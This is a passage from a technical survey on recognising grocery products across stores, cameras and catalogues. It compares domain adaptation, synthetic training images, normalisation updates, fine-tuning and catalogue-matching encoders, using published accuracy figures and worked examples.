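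Generated images explain only part of that rise. In the pretrained network with category margins, they added 1.4 points, or about four crops. In a small network trained from random weights with a fixed margin, they added 16 points. Pretraining on general photographs had apparently already provided much of the robustness that the generated images were meant to add. The versions without generated images used ordinary augmentation, such as blur and colour changes, so the 1.4 points are the gain over a much simpler technique.

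### Aligning the features of two domains

Adversarial alignment changes the features a network computes from images, not the images themselves. If the features of shelf crops are indistinguishable from those of studio images, a classifier trained on the studio images should also work on the shelf crops. *An Adversarial Domain Adaptation Network for Cross-Domain Fine-Grained Recognition* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to groceries.

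Their network has a feature extractor F, a product classifier C and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that a feature list came from the target domain. The basic objective is

min over F and C, max over D: L_class + α · L_domain

L_domain = average of D(F(x)) over target crops + average of 1 − D(F(x)) over source crops

L_class is the usual classification error on labelled source images. If the discriminator D gives target crops an average score of 0.9 and source crops 0.2, L_domain is 0.9 + (1 − 0.2) = 1.7. D is trained to raise this number, while the feature extractor is trained to lower it by removing information that distinguishes the domains, such as the glare on shelf photographs. When D can no longer separate the domains, its average score is the same for both and L_domain is 1.

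Wang and colleagues also added a mask that keeps only the parts of the image where the network's features respond more strongly than average. A second pass classifies the masked image, and the system averages the two results. This should help with products that differ only in small details.

They tested the method on DA-Retail, their dataset of studio, shelf and web images, using 200 products such as instant noodles and yogurt. The table gives the results for CaffeNet, an older network, which they adapted without target labels.

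| Training images | Test images | No adaptation | Alignment | Alignment and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | Shelf | 40.4% | 48.9% | 53.4% |
| Web | Shelf | 32.3% | 46.6% | 47.8% |
| Shelf | Studio | 30.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Web | Studio | 28.9% | 34.2% | 35.1% |
| Studio | Web | 13.5% | 16.4% | 17.4% |
| Shelf | Web | 13.3% | 15.3% | 17.2% |

Alignment helped in every direction, by 2 to 14 points, but even the best result is too low for a shelf audit. A stronger network, ResNet, reached 56.1% with the full method when adapting from studio to shelf images. Web images were the hardest to classify, partly because one picture can show several products. Wang and colleagues also blame frequent packaging changes for noisy web images of instant noodles, and aligning features cannot teach a network what a new pack looks like.

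### How alignment can match the wrong products

Alignment compares whole collections of crops, so it pushes the network to remove differences in stock too. In the earlier cola example, 80% of the brand's cans in store A are regular, but only 40% in store B. If the features from the two stores have exactly the same distribution, the classifier must give each name to the same share of cans in both. A classifier that is right about every can in store A will therefore call 80% of store B's cans regular, including at least two thirds of the sugar-free ones, so at least 40% of its answers there will be wrong.

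The same argument works for any number of products. After perfect alignment,

error in A + error in B ≥ ½ · Σ |P_A(y) − P_B(y)|

where the sum runs over all the products. For the cola, the right-hand side is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) extends a related published limit to any number of classes.

Experiments on images of handwritten digits and house numbers show the effect during training. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), accuracy on the target images rose quickly and then fell, even as accuracy on the source images kept improving. The fall was larger when the class shares differed more. A developer could stop training at the peak, but would need labelled target images to identify it.

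Some methods allow for class shares that differ between stores. *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2019) estimates each class's share of the target images from their average features. It then reweights the source images before the discriminator compares the two sets. In the cola example, this would give both stores a 40:60 mix of regular and sugar-free cans. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) estimates the shares and also tries to align each class separately.

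These corrections depend on good estimates of the shares, which are hard to get for thousands of products. Also, if store B sells a product that store A doesn't, such as cherry cola, alignment pushes its crops towards some other product because store A has no cherry cola features for them to match. Adaptation is therefore risky when the stock has changed a lot, as the *RLSbench* results also suggested.

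### Synthetic images of a checkout

Automatic checkout became a popular test of adaptation because studio images of single products are easy to make and real checkout images are much more cluttered. The *RPC* dataset covers 200 products, with 53,739 photographs of single products, mostly on a turntable, and 30,000 checkout photographs of several products lying on a white board. The checkout photographs show 12 items on average, and the system's result for a photograph counts as correct only if it gets every product and every quantity right.

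The dataset's creators trained a detector on four sets of images. The first contained only the single-product photographs. For the second, they cut out the products and pasted them together at random. For the third, they gave the pasted images realistic light and shadows using CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate between two kinds of picture without matching pairs. The fourth combined the second and third sets.

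Li, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Data Priming Network for Automatic Check-Out*, improved the cut-outs and removed unrealistic poses, such as a bag standing on its edge. They then adapted the detector to unlabelled checkout photographs:

1. Train a network on the synthetic images to do two jobs: detect each product and estimate the total number of items.
2. Run it on the real photographs.
3. Keep a photograph only if the number of detections with more than 95% confidence equals the estimated total.
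4. Train the detector further on these photographs, using its own answers as labels.

| Training | Photographs with every item right |
|---|---|
| Single-product photographs | 0.01% |
| Pasted images | 9.27% |
| Restyled images | 45.60% |
| Pasted and restyled images | 56.68% |
| The same, with better cut-outs and poses | 72.83% |
| The same, with adaptation to real photographs | 80.51% |

If errors on different items were independent, 56.68% would correspond to about 95% accuracy per item, and 80.51% to about 98%. Better synthetic images added 16 points and adaptation added nearly 8. Li and colleagues adapted the detector to the same photographs they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on photographs taken later.

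The check in step 3 was essential. 90.7% of the photographs it selected were correct. When Li and colleagues used only the detector's confidence, 34.9% of the selected data were unreliable, and adaptation lowered the accuracy of the version trained on restyled images alone from 70.80% to 69.03%. Using both checks raised it to 77.91%. A store with many lookalike products would produce more of these confident errors.

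Later work got better results from the source images. *IncreACO*, by Yang and colleagues, reached 77.15% with more realistic synthetic images, compared with 72.83% for Li and colleagues' version without adaptation. *Automatic Check-Out via Prototype-based Classifier Learning from Single-Product Exemplars*, by Chen, Wei and colleagues, used no synthetic images. It built each product's classifier from the average features of its single-product photographs, and reports 86.69% with one detector and 92.05% with a stronger one. However, its method description includes checkout photographs with product labels and boxes, so it may have used information that the earlier methods didn't.

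The way customers hold products can change the images as much as the camera does. In *Training with Product Digital Twins for AutoRetail Checkout*, Yao, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied a checkout where people pass products under a camera by hand. They could render any number of training images from 3D models of 116 products, but random viewpoints didn't match the way people hold things. For example, a customer usually shows the camera the front or back of a bag of crisps and rarely its edge.

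For each product, Yao and colleagues selected eight varied frames from unlabelled video and used a network to predict which product each showed. They then adjusted the rotation, camera position and lighting of the 3D model, one setting at a time, until the rendering resembled the frame. They made small random changes to these "digital twins" to produce 22,000 training images. The system's F1 score, which counted a prediction as correct only if both the product and the time were right, rose from 27.9 with random settings to 43.4. Adding real frames with automatic labels raised it another 2.2 points. The test used the remaining video from the same setup, so it doesn't show how the result would change with another store's customers.

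### A new camera at the self-checkout

In *NLP Cross-Domain Recognition of Retail Products*, Pettersson, Oucheikh and Löfström (2022) studied a problem closer to that of moving a working system. They changed the camera and lens at a self-checkout, or moved them, which also affected lighting, reflections and how much of the product was visible. Software read the words on the pack, and BERT, a language model, identified the product from that text rather than directly from the image.

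They report only a small loss after the change, and a few extra training examples from the new setup brought performance close to that of a classifier trained on the original setup. Their abstract doesn't give the size of the loss or the number of examples. Text is a sensible choice for this kind of shift because a new lens doesn't change the words on a carton, as long as they stay legible. It would help less with loose fruit or a pack that faces away from the camera.

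Transferring models between environments remained an open problem. Pettersson's project description, NAISS's *Product Recognition for Retail* (2024), lists it as one of four main challenges for grocery recognition. NAISS, Sweden's academic supercomputing organisation, gives the same list for a project due to end in February 2026.

### Updating the normalisation statistics

A cheaper form of adaptation leaves the network's trained weights unchanged. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each feature on a common scale:

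z′ = g · (z − μ) / σ + c

Here z is the value of a feature, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in the training data, and g and c are numbers the network learned. Test-time adaptation replaces μ and σ with values from the new store's crops and needs no labels. Wang and colleagues cite an early version of this method, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation* (2017), but do not measure its effect on their shelf images.

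Suppose a feature that responds to red has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in store A. A red coffee jar scores 65, so its normalised value is 1.5 (taking g as 1 and c as 0). In store B, a different camera lowers every score by 15. The jar now scores 50, and normalising with store A's statistics gives 0, the same as for an average pack in store A. Using store B's mean of 35 instead gives 1.5 again.

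This works because the camera changed all the products in the same way. The method fails when all the crops show the same product, as they often do in a shelf photograph. If software computes the statistics from 40 crops of the same red jar in store A, their mean would be about 65, so the jar's normalised value would be 0 even though nothing had changed, and the network would lose the colour that identifies the jar. The standard deviation might also shrink from 10 to 2, which would exaggerate glare. A reflection that raised one jar's score by 2 points would then raise its normalised value by 1 instead of 0.2.

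Developers can reduce this risk by computing the statistics from crops taken all over the store, with roughly equal numbers of each predicted product. They can also mix the old and new values:

μ = (1 − r) · μ_A + r · μ_B

With r = 0.2, a single-product batch in store A would move the mean only from 50 to 53, and the jar would keep a value of 1.2. But the correction for the camera would be weaker, because the mean in store B would move from 50 to 47 instead of to 35. Many newer networks use other kinds of normalisation, which have no stored averages to replace.

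### Ordinary training on varied data

Another approach, domain generalisation, prepares the classifier for stores that the developer has no photographs of. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) defines it as training without access to the target domain, typically on data from several source domains. Researchers have proposed many special training methods, and the obvious comparison is with ordinary training on the pooled data from all sources.

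Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), tuning ordinary training and the special methods with equal care on seven image datasets. No method beat ordinary training by more than about one point on average. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues then published *WILDS* (2021), a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new camera-trap locations and new hospitals. Models from ordinary training performed substantially worse in the new places, and the existing special methods generally did not close the gap.

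More recent evidence also suggests that data and context help more than special training methods. Zhang and colleagues found that their catalogue-matching system became steadily more accurate as its training data grew in volume and variety. In *Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start* (2026), a study of recognising milling tools, less than half of the gain from training on catalogue pictures carried over to real photographs. One approach that ranked near the top on catalogue pictures did worse than an untrained baseline on the real photographs. Removing colour and using the order sheet helped most. The test had only about 50 real photographs, too few to rank the leading approaches.

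Removing colour would be a bad idea for groceries, because colour often distinguishes two flavours. The order sheet has a closer equivalent in a store's product list. Suppose a classifier has 2,000 labels and the new store sells 800 of those products. Software can ignore the other 1,200 scores, which prevents the classifier from labelling a crop as a product the store doesn't sell. This needs no photographs or training, but the classifier couldn't identify products missing from an outdated list.

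Augmentation also takes little human labor. In *Detecting retail products in situ using CNN without human effort labeling*, Yi, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on studio images of 324 products. They covered random parts of the packs with black blocks or pieces of other products to imitate a crowded shelf. Software outlined the products in the training images, a job they estimate often takes people months.

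| Test images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Studio, same camera | 0.86 |
| Studio, smartphone | 0.83 |
| Conveyor belt | 0.84 |
| Store shelf | 0.79 |

The loss from studio to shelf was only 7 points, without using any images from the target. Yi and colleagues had 5,000 images of each product from nine cameras, far more than the one packshot per product that Tonioni and Di Stefano used. Yi and colleagues did not report results without the artificial obstructions, so the large and varied training set may be the main reason the loss was small.

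A chain can get variety like that of the nine cameras by collecting photographs from many stores. If it can afford to label 10,000 crops, 500 from each of 20 stores will usually train a better classifier for a new store than 10,000 from one, because they include more kinds of lighting, neighbouring products and packaging. The chain can check this with leave-one-store-out testing, varying the number of training stores while keeping the total number of crops fixed.

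### Labelling a few crops in the new store

Local fine-tuning means training an existing classifier a little further on labelled crops from the target store. Unlike alignment, it can teach the classifier new packaging and, if the label list is extended, new products. If a person takes ten seconds per crop, labelling 1,000 crops takes just under three hours.

The gain per label varies. George and colleagues used 140 photographs to get their 4-point gain from active learning, each labelled only with a broad class, such as coffee. Labelling every crop with its exact product takes more work but can correct more specific errors.

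Self-checkouts can supply labels with little extra effort, from scans and menu choices. In *Barcodeless Food Products Recognition for Retail Self-checkout Service*, Čiapas (2024) estimates that one machine records nearly 10,000 images a week, based on 1,400 transactions of seven products each. Čiapas considers manual labelling unsustainable because the product range changes often. Lighting and camera angle also differ between machines, so images from each machine are useful.

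Some of these labels are wrong. Čiapas cites a survey of 13 retailers in which 43.4% of baskets contained an incorrectly chosen product. If each basket held seven items and mistakes were independent and equally likely for every item, about 8% of all items would be wrong, and the share would be higher among items chosen from a menu. A developer can train on such labels but should test on a smaller set that someone has checked.

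It also matters which products get labels. Wang and colleagues added labelled target images for the 100 most common products and tested on the other 100, for which they had only source images. Without adaptation, accuracy from studio to shelf was 24.1%, compared with 40.4% when they used no target labels and tested on all 200 products. Accuracy also dropped on their car and office datasets. The less common products may be harder, but the network had also received shelf images of only half the products, so it could learn that anything with a shelf background belonged to that half. With alignment, the mask and an extra loss that brings images of the same product together, accuracy was 47.4%.

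A retailer that labels only best sellers in a new store could cause the same problem. It is safer to label a few crops of as many products as possible and mix them with crops from the source stores during fine-tuning. The test photographs should come from different shelves than the fine-tuning crops.

Fine-tuning can also make the classifier forget what it learned in the source stores. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy in store B from 80% to 90% but lowers it from 95% to 91% in each of nine older stores. If the chain uses the new version everywhere, average accuracy across the ten stores falls from 93.5% to 90.9%. Tonioni and Di Stefano, Wang, Li, Yao and their colleagues don't report accuracy on the source images after adaptation, so their experiments on shelf and checkout images don't show how large this loss usually is.

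Keeping a separate version for store B avoids the loss, but the chain then has another classifier to maintain and test whenever a product changes. Mixing in source crops reduces the loss while keeping one classifier for all stores. In either case, the chain should rerun the old stores' test sets before replacing the classifier in those stores.

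## Matching photographs against a catalogue, 2023 to 2026

A chain that uses a fixed classifier has to retrain it, and test it again in every store, whenever a supplier launches a product or redesigns a pack. Until the new version is ready, the system can't recognise the new product, which Srivastava calls a "blind spot" in *RetailKLIP* (2023). With catalogue matching, the system can name the product as soon as a developer adds a picture of it to the catalogue.

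The network in such a system is an encoder, which turns a picture into an embedding. Software computes the embeddings of all the catalogue pictures in advance. For each crop, it then returns the product whose picture has the nearest embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose a crop's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), an oat drink's packshot has (0.6, 0.8) and a soy drink's has (1, 0). Multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results gives the cosine similarity:

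oat drink: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

soy drink: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80

The software answers "oat drink". To add a rice drink, it stores two more numbers and leaves the network alone.

Matching against a catalogue handles new products better than new stores. The encoder still learned from particular photographs, so a different camera can move the embedding of every crop away from its packshot, and adding packshots doesn't correct that.

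### The 2018 pipeline

Tonioni and colleagues built an early version with neural networks in 2018. They wanted a system that developers could train once and then use in new stores and on new packs. They used their videos from other stores only to train the detector, and tested the whole system on the shelf photographs in the Grocery Products dataset.

The encoder was trained on 3,288 packshots, one per food product, and no store photographs. Training used a triplet loss like the one in the later work with generated images. Because each product had only one picture, software made a second by blurring and cropping the packshot and changing its brightness and colours.

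Three further steps corrected some of the errors:

1. Compare small regions of the crop with the same regions of the best-matching packshots, and reorder the matches.
2. Discard the answer if the two best matches are almost equally close.
3. If most of the confident matches in a photograph belong to one category, such as coffee, remove products of other categories from the candidates.

On the customer task, which requires one example of each visible product, mean average precision (mAP) was 21.5% with a general-purpose encoder, 27.8% after training on packshots and 36.0% with all three steps. The best earlier result was about 24%. The category step could cause errors on mixed shelves.

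### One reference picture per product

Srivastava started from a much stronger encoder, the image half of a CLIP model trained on about two billion captioned web pictures. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get nearby embeddings. Srivastava then trained the image network further on RP6K, a private collection of over a million images of 6,500 products.

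The training used ArcFace, a loss function from face recognition. Each product in the training set has a centre, and θ_j is the angle between an image's embedding and the centre of product j. For an image of product y, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) / (exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s · cos θ_j)) ]

Here m is a margin and s is a scaling constant. Suppose the margin is 30 degrees, and an image lies 40 degrees from its own product's centre and 60 degrees from the next nearest centre. The image is already closest to the right product, but the loss adds the margin and uses 70 degrees instead of 40, so training keeps pulling the image closer to that product's centre. This leaves gaps between the products in the training set. Researchers hope that products outside the training set will also end up well separated.

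CLIP encoders can lose accuracy when developers train them further. Srivastava therefore set the learning rate of each block in the network to 0.7 times that of the block above. In a network with 24 blocks, the lowest block changes about 3,700 times more slowly than the top one, which protects the general features it learned from web pictures.

The system needs one picture of each product to name the products in a new dataset. The table compares it with methods that retrain some or all of a network on the products in the test.

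| Method | GroZi-120 | CAPG-GP |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the whole network | 60.4% | 84.1% |
| Retraining with Srivastava's 2020 techniques | 72.3% | 92.2% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 76.2% | 87.6% |
| RetailKLIP, no retraining | 82.8% | 88.6% |

Srivastava made sure RP6K contained none of the products in these two tests. The advantage is largest on GroZi-120, the studio-to-shelf test. Some of it probably comes from CLIP's larger training set, but Srivastava gives no result for CLIP before the grocery training, so the table doesn't show how much.

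On RP2K, the system identified 87.7% of the test crops correctly, using one training crop of each product as its reference picture. Neither this figure nor the 95% for a fully trained network can be taken as accuracy in a new store, because the training and test crops may come from the same stores.

### Learning from pairs of shelf and catalogue pictures

Zhang and colleagues at Walmart trained their method, Cat2Real, on 196,531 store images of 26,910 products and 409,891 catalogue images of 45,243 products. Earlier researchers lacked such a large set of labelled shelf crops to pair with catalogue pictures. Some labels came from people who drew boxes on photographs of whole shelf sections, and others from an app that scans a product's barcode and photographs the product at the same time.

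Each training step uses a store crop, a catalogue image of the same product (the positive) and a catalogue image of a different product (the negative). The loss is a triplet loss like Tonioni and Di Stefano's, but with squared distances and a fixed margin.

A badly chosen pair can teach the encoder the wrong thing. Suppose a crop shows the side of a cereal box, the positive is a picture of the box's front, and the negative is the side of a different cereal. The side views look alike, so the encoder has to ignore the viewpoint and the cereal's details together, and training can become unstable. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the pictures in three stages:

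1. The positive is the product's main packshot, and the negative is the main packshot of another product in the same category. The resulting encoder is good enough to measure which products and pictures look alike.
2. The positive is the catalogue picture most similar to the crop, which usually shows the same side of the pack. The negative comes from the 50 products most similar to the right one. If even the best catalogue picture of the right product has a similarity below 0.85, the crop is left out.
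3. The selection works as in the second stage, but the software recalculates the similarities with the latest version of the encoder at every step. It also picks whichever picture of the negative product is closest to the crop.

In the last two stages, the chance of choosing the product at rank i as the negative is

P_i = (N − i + 1) / (1 + 2 + … + N)

With N = 50, the closest lookalike has a 3.9% chance (50 / 1,275) and the fiftieth has a 0.08% chance. The encoder therefore trains mostly on hard cases, such as two flavours of one brand, but not always on the same few pairs.

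The test used 5,043 crops of 1,865 products, and the encoder had to match each crop to one of 2,155 candidates. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are general-purpose encoders trained on unlabelled pictures.

| Encoder | Image size | First match right, untuned | First match right, Cat2Real | Right product in first five, Cat2Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 224 pixels | 35.53% | 76.34% | 93.13% |
| DINOv3 | 224 pixels | 49.77% | 78.80% | 94.41% |
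| DINOv3 | 384 pixels | 53.83% | 80.73% | 94.70% |

The best commercial encoder in the comparison, Gemini-Embedding-2, scored 68.71%. It was not trained on Walmart's crops, so the 12-point gap reflects the value of a retailer's own data as much as that of the method.

| Training of DINOv3 at 384 pixels | First match right |
|---|---|
| None on groceries | 53.83% |
| Stage 1 | 73.77% |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 78.45% |
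| All three stages | 80.73% |
| All three, without lookalikes as negatives | 74.81% |
| All three, without matching the viewpoint | 77.42% |
| All three, without removing poor crops | 79.52% |
| All three, with four negatives per crop | 76.37% |

Three quarters of the gain came from the first stage, which needs only category labels and main packshots. A smaller retailer could get much of the benefit without the more elaborate selection if it has labelled crops. Of the later refinements, choosing lookalikes as negatives helped most.

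### New products are not new stores

Retailers can't keep collecting labelled crops of every new product, so Zhang and colleagues also removed all test products from the training data and retrained the encoder. The share of correct first matches fell only from 80.73% to 80.23%. The encoder had apparently learned how shelf photographs differ from packshots in general, and could apply this to products it had not been trained on.

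Another experiment supports this. Trained on crops from only 6 of the 52 product categories, the encoder reached 75.77% accuracy, 22 points above the untuned version. Accuracy rose to 76.87% with 12 categories, 78.19% with 22 and 78.89% with 31. The number of training images also grew, from about 68,000 to 122,000, so the added categories may not explain the whole rise.

These tests hold out products and categories, but Zhang and colleagues mention no held-out store, so a test crop of a new soup could come from a store that also supplied training photographs. The half-point loss is good evidence that Walmart can add a product without retraining, but it does not measure what would happen in a store with different cameras or in another chain. To find out, the engineers could train the model without the test products or any photographs from the test stores, then compare the result with 80.23%.

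Researchers could also test matching on Baz's Retail-YU dataset, which averages 69 images per product and covers drinks, snacks, cleaning goods and personal care. Its description doesn't list the stores or give accuracy for matching between shelf crops and web pictures in either direction.

The 80.73% is also an unweighted mean of the accuracies in 43 categories, so 24 crops of bread count as much as 200 crops of cheese. Weighting each category by its number of crops gives about 77.7%. Neither figure is weighted by the mix of categories in a real store, which would be different again.

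| Category | Test crops | First match right | Right product in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meals | 103 | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Cold cereal | 63 | 93.7% | 100% |
| Yogurt | 191 | 88.5% | 96.9% |
| Coffee | 200 | 82.0% | 95.0% |
| Milk creamers | 200 | 68.0% | 95.5% |
| Cheese | 200 | 61.5% | 90.5% |
| Painkillers | 164 | 61.0% | 88.4% |
| Motor oil | 200 | 51.5% | 86.5% |

The accuracy of catalogue matching therefore still depends on the product mix. If 80% of a chiller's crops showed yogurt and 20% showed cheese, accuracy at these rates would be 83%. If the shares were reversed, it would be 67% with the same encoder and catalogue.

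Training on Walmart's crops did not help in every category. On frozen pizza, Gemini-Embedding-2 matched 94.7% of crops correctly and Cat2Real 78.7%. With 94 crops, chance is unlikely to explain all of that difference. A retailer that replaces a general encoder with its own should compare the two in each category.

### Matching to written descriptions

A catalogue can also consist of text. In *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models*, Maminta and Atienza compared 190 open models that match pictures to words, without training any of them on groceries. The test had 409 products, each with one short description of its brand, colour, shape and size, and used only photographs of the front of the pack.

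The best model ranked the right description first 77.0% of the time and in its top five 94.5% of the time. For a can of chicken corn chowder, one model ranked chicken and dumplings first, and its top five were all soups in red cans.

The quality of the training data mattered more than the size of the network. One network scored 44.3% after training on a general collection of web pictures and 60.8% after training on a more carefully filtered one. A model with 150 million parameters (the numbers a network learns) scored 65.3%, slightly more than one with 351 million. Larger images helped only up to a point. One model scored 70.1% at 384 pixels and 70.0% at 512.

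These results are not comparable with Walmart's, because the products, photographs and form of the catalogue all differ. But they suggest that both kinds of matching can easily narrow the catalogue to similar products and then have trouble choosing the exact one. Text may have an advantage in a new store, since a product usually keeps its name when its packaging changes. However, the descriptions in this test prioritised visual details such as colour, which a redesign would make wrong.

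Maminta and Atienza suggest adding a second network that only reorders the first few matches. If the right product is among the first five 94.5% of the time, and the second network ranks it first in 90% of those cases, accuracy would be 0.945 × 0.90, or about 85%.

*PRISM* (2025) describes a system that matches products in shopping carts against a catalogue. An image-text model shortlists 35 products, another network removes the background, and a third compares fine details of the cropped photograph with those of the shortlisted pictures. The shortlist makes the method fast enough to use, because comparing details with every product in the catalogue would take too long. The paper reports a 4.21% gain in correct first matches over earlier retrieval methods. Removing the background might also help in a new store, because it takes away trays and price tags, but the experiment did not test moving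 between stores.

*Split-Check*, designed for smart vending machines, divides the work differently. A detector first assigns each item to a broad group, and image matching then finds the product within that group. In both designs, if the right product isn't in the shortlist or the assigned group, the detailed comparison can't identify it.

### The fourth 7-Eleven store

In *Real-time Retail Planogram Compliance Application Using Computer Vision and Virtual Shelves*, Ou, Ponce and colleagues tested a system for 7-Eleven in Taiwan on a store excluded from training, a rarer kind of test. They photographed four stores of different sizes and layouts over three consecutive days each, then trained on three and tested on the fourth. Two of their three networks classified 99.86% of the fourth store's crops correctly, and the other classified 99.70% correctly.

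These networks sort photographs into a fixed set of 471 products instead of matching them against a catalogue. The paper doesn't report accuracy on new photographs from the three source stores, but that accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the move lowered the best networks' accuracy by at most 0.14 points. This is by far the smallest loss in any test of a product classifier described so far.

A standardised chain makes the move much easier. Head office decides what the stores sell and where it goes on the shelves, and the packs are the same throughout the country. This project used one planogram for each type of shelf and left separate versions for individual stores for later. The photographs mostly show products in their proper places, facing forward. The team took all the pictures, within a few days in each store, so seasonal packs and differences between photographers were unlikely to cause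 errors.

The labelling may have made the test even easier. Software grouped similar crops using their embeddings, and people then checked the groups. This method can leave out crops that fit no group, which are often blurred or half-hidden. The test also can't show how much accuracy varies between stores, because only one store was held out. A later passage in the paper counts three stores instead of four, which makes the split less certain.

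Ou and colleagues also tested the networks with little or no grocery training, because the chain often introduces limited editions.

| Network | Five training images per product | No grocery training, nearest crop |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.75% | 97.66% |
| ResNet101 | 64.54% | 97.98% |
| FAN hybrid | 98.33% | 98.39% |

The abstract gives 98.39% as the result for unseen products with five samples each, but that figure comes from the test without any grocery training. The result was 98.33% when the networks trained on five images of every product they were later tested on.

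The nearest-crop test did not use a catalogue either. The researchers compared the test crops with one another and counted an answer as right if a crop's nearest neighbour showed the same product. The neighbour could be the same bottle in another photograph of the same shelf, or in the next frame of a video. This is a much easier task than matching a shelf crop to a packshot, for which untuned DINOv3 scored 53.83% on Walmart's products. The 98.39% score is therefore not a measure of how well the system would identify a new product from a single studio picture.

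The abstract describes the system as deployed in more than 7,000 stores. The rest of the paper reports successful use in real stores, but it refers to "future deployment" in thousands of stores and to training data from 25 shelves. It gives no accuracy at that scale, so 7,000 is best read as the size of the chain.

Once the system has named the packs, it compares each row with the planogram using the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to align DNA sequences. The algorithm assigns a penalty to each missing, extra or wrong product and selects the alignment with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the planogram lists green tea, black tea, milk tea and oolong, and the photograph shows green tea, milk tea and oolong. The algorithm reports only that the black tea is missing, whereas a place-by-place comparison would find errors in the last three places. Employees can photograph a long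 shelf in several parts, and the software joins the rows before the comparison. A misnamed pack would still show up as a wrong product, so naming errors in a new store would send staff to correct shelves that were already in order.

### Old packshots, sizes and missing entries

Matching moves part of the maintenance from the network to the catalogue. Zhang and colleagues found that Walmart's catalogue had missing packshots, products with few viewing angles, and pictures of a different product from the one labelled. Some secondary pictures were advertising or unrelated to the product. A wrong catalogue picture can do more harm than a wrong training label, which is only one example among many, because it can cause a product to be misidentified in every store at once, though the error is also quick to correct everywhere.

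Outdated packshots affect stores unevenly. When a coffee changes from a brown jar to a red one, store A may sell the new jar in March while store B still has the old one in May. Replacing the packshot in March would fix the matching in store A but cause errors in store B. The chain should keep both pictures under the same product until no store has the old jar, then remove the old picture, because a later decaffeinated coffee in a brown jar could match it.

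Package sizes are hard to tell apart in matching because a pack of any size usually fills the frame of its packshot. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which Cat2Real picks the right volume and the commercial encoder doesn't, but they don't report accuracy for sizes alone.

Similar-looking products remain the largest problem in most of these tests. Sah and colleagues expect frequent confusion between similar packs in their Indian stores, and propose reading the label text as further evidence. They also note that photographs show little of each pack's front when packs lie on top of one another, a problem that better catalogue images don't solve.

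The software gives a product with no catalogue entry the name of the nearest product that has one, a mistake a fixed classifier would also make. A limit on the distance can reject some of these crops, but like any rejection threshold, it can also reject correct matches. The village butter is a typical case, because a small dairy may never have sent the chain a packshot. An employee can scan its barcode and photograph it on the shelf to provide a reference image. This photograph may match better than a packshot because it has the store's own lighting, though it could also match other products in the same tray.

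### Searching only what the store sells

A chain's catalogue contains many products that a given store doesn't stock, and some of them look like products it does. Suppose the chain sells ordinary and organic apple juice in almost identical cartons. A blurred crop of the ordinary juice is at a distance of 0.20 from the organic packshot and 0.21 from the ordinary one, so a search of the whole catalogue gives the wrong answer. If store B doesn't sell the organic juice, searching only the store's product list gives the right answer.

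The benefit of a shorter list depends on which products it removes. Tonioni and colleagues matched the packs in 70 shelf photographs against about 3,200 food products, and then against only 182. The smaller set raised their full system's mAP from 73.5% to 76.9%, and raised the mAP of an older method that matches distinctive points from 47.3% to 66.4%. A better encoder therefore gains less from a short list, at least on these photographs of mostly rigid packs.

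In the later experiments with generated images, adding about 5,100 products to the candidates lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. None of the added products was food, so few resembled the packs on the shelves. Conversely, a store's product list doesn't help distinguish the two apple juices if the store sells both.

Walmart's 2,155 candidates already resemble a single store's product list, and they include the right answer for the test crops. The 80.73% figure would probably be lower against a complete catalogue, or with a list that lacked some of the right products.

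Like a fixed classifier, a system with an outdated list cannot name some products. If store B starts selling the organic juice on Monday but its list isn't updated until Friday, the system will misname every carton of it for four days. Even a sharp crop at a distance of 0.05 from the organic packshot will get another name, because the software never compares the two.

The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of crops whose product is on the list. Then

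accuracy with the list = c × accuracy on listed products

Suppose a search of the whole catalogue is right for 80% of crops, and a search of only the list is right for 88% of the crops whose product is on it. If the list covers 97% of the crops, the list search has an accuracy of 0.97 × 88%, or about 85%. If the list covers only 85%, accuracy is about 75%, and the chain would do better to search the whole catalogue. The two methods are equally accurate when the list covers 80 / 88, or about 91%, of the crops.

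A list that is slightly too long is therefore safer than one that is too short. An extra product causes errors only if it resembles something on the shelf, while a missing product is misidentified every time. The chain can add products before their first delivery and keep them for some weeks after their last delivery. Building the list from recent sales would be a mistake, because a new product would be missing until somebody bought it, and a slow seller might drop off while still on the shelf.

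Developers can also run both searches and compare the results. For the sharp crop of organic juice, the nearest packshot on the list might be the ordinary juice at a distance of 0.19, while the whole catalogue contains one at 0.05. Such a large difference suggests that the list is out of date, and someone can check the shelf. For the blurred crop, the distances were 0.21 and 0.20, so the software can safely keep the answer from the list. The comparison finds nothing when the new product is also missing from the whole catalogue.
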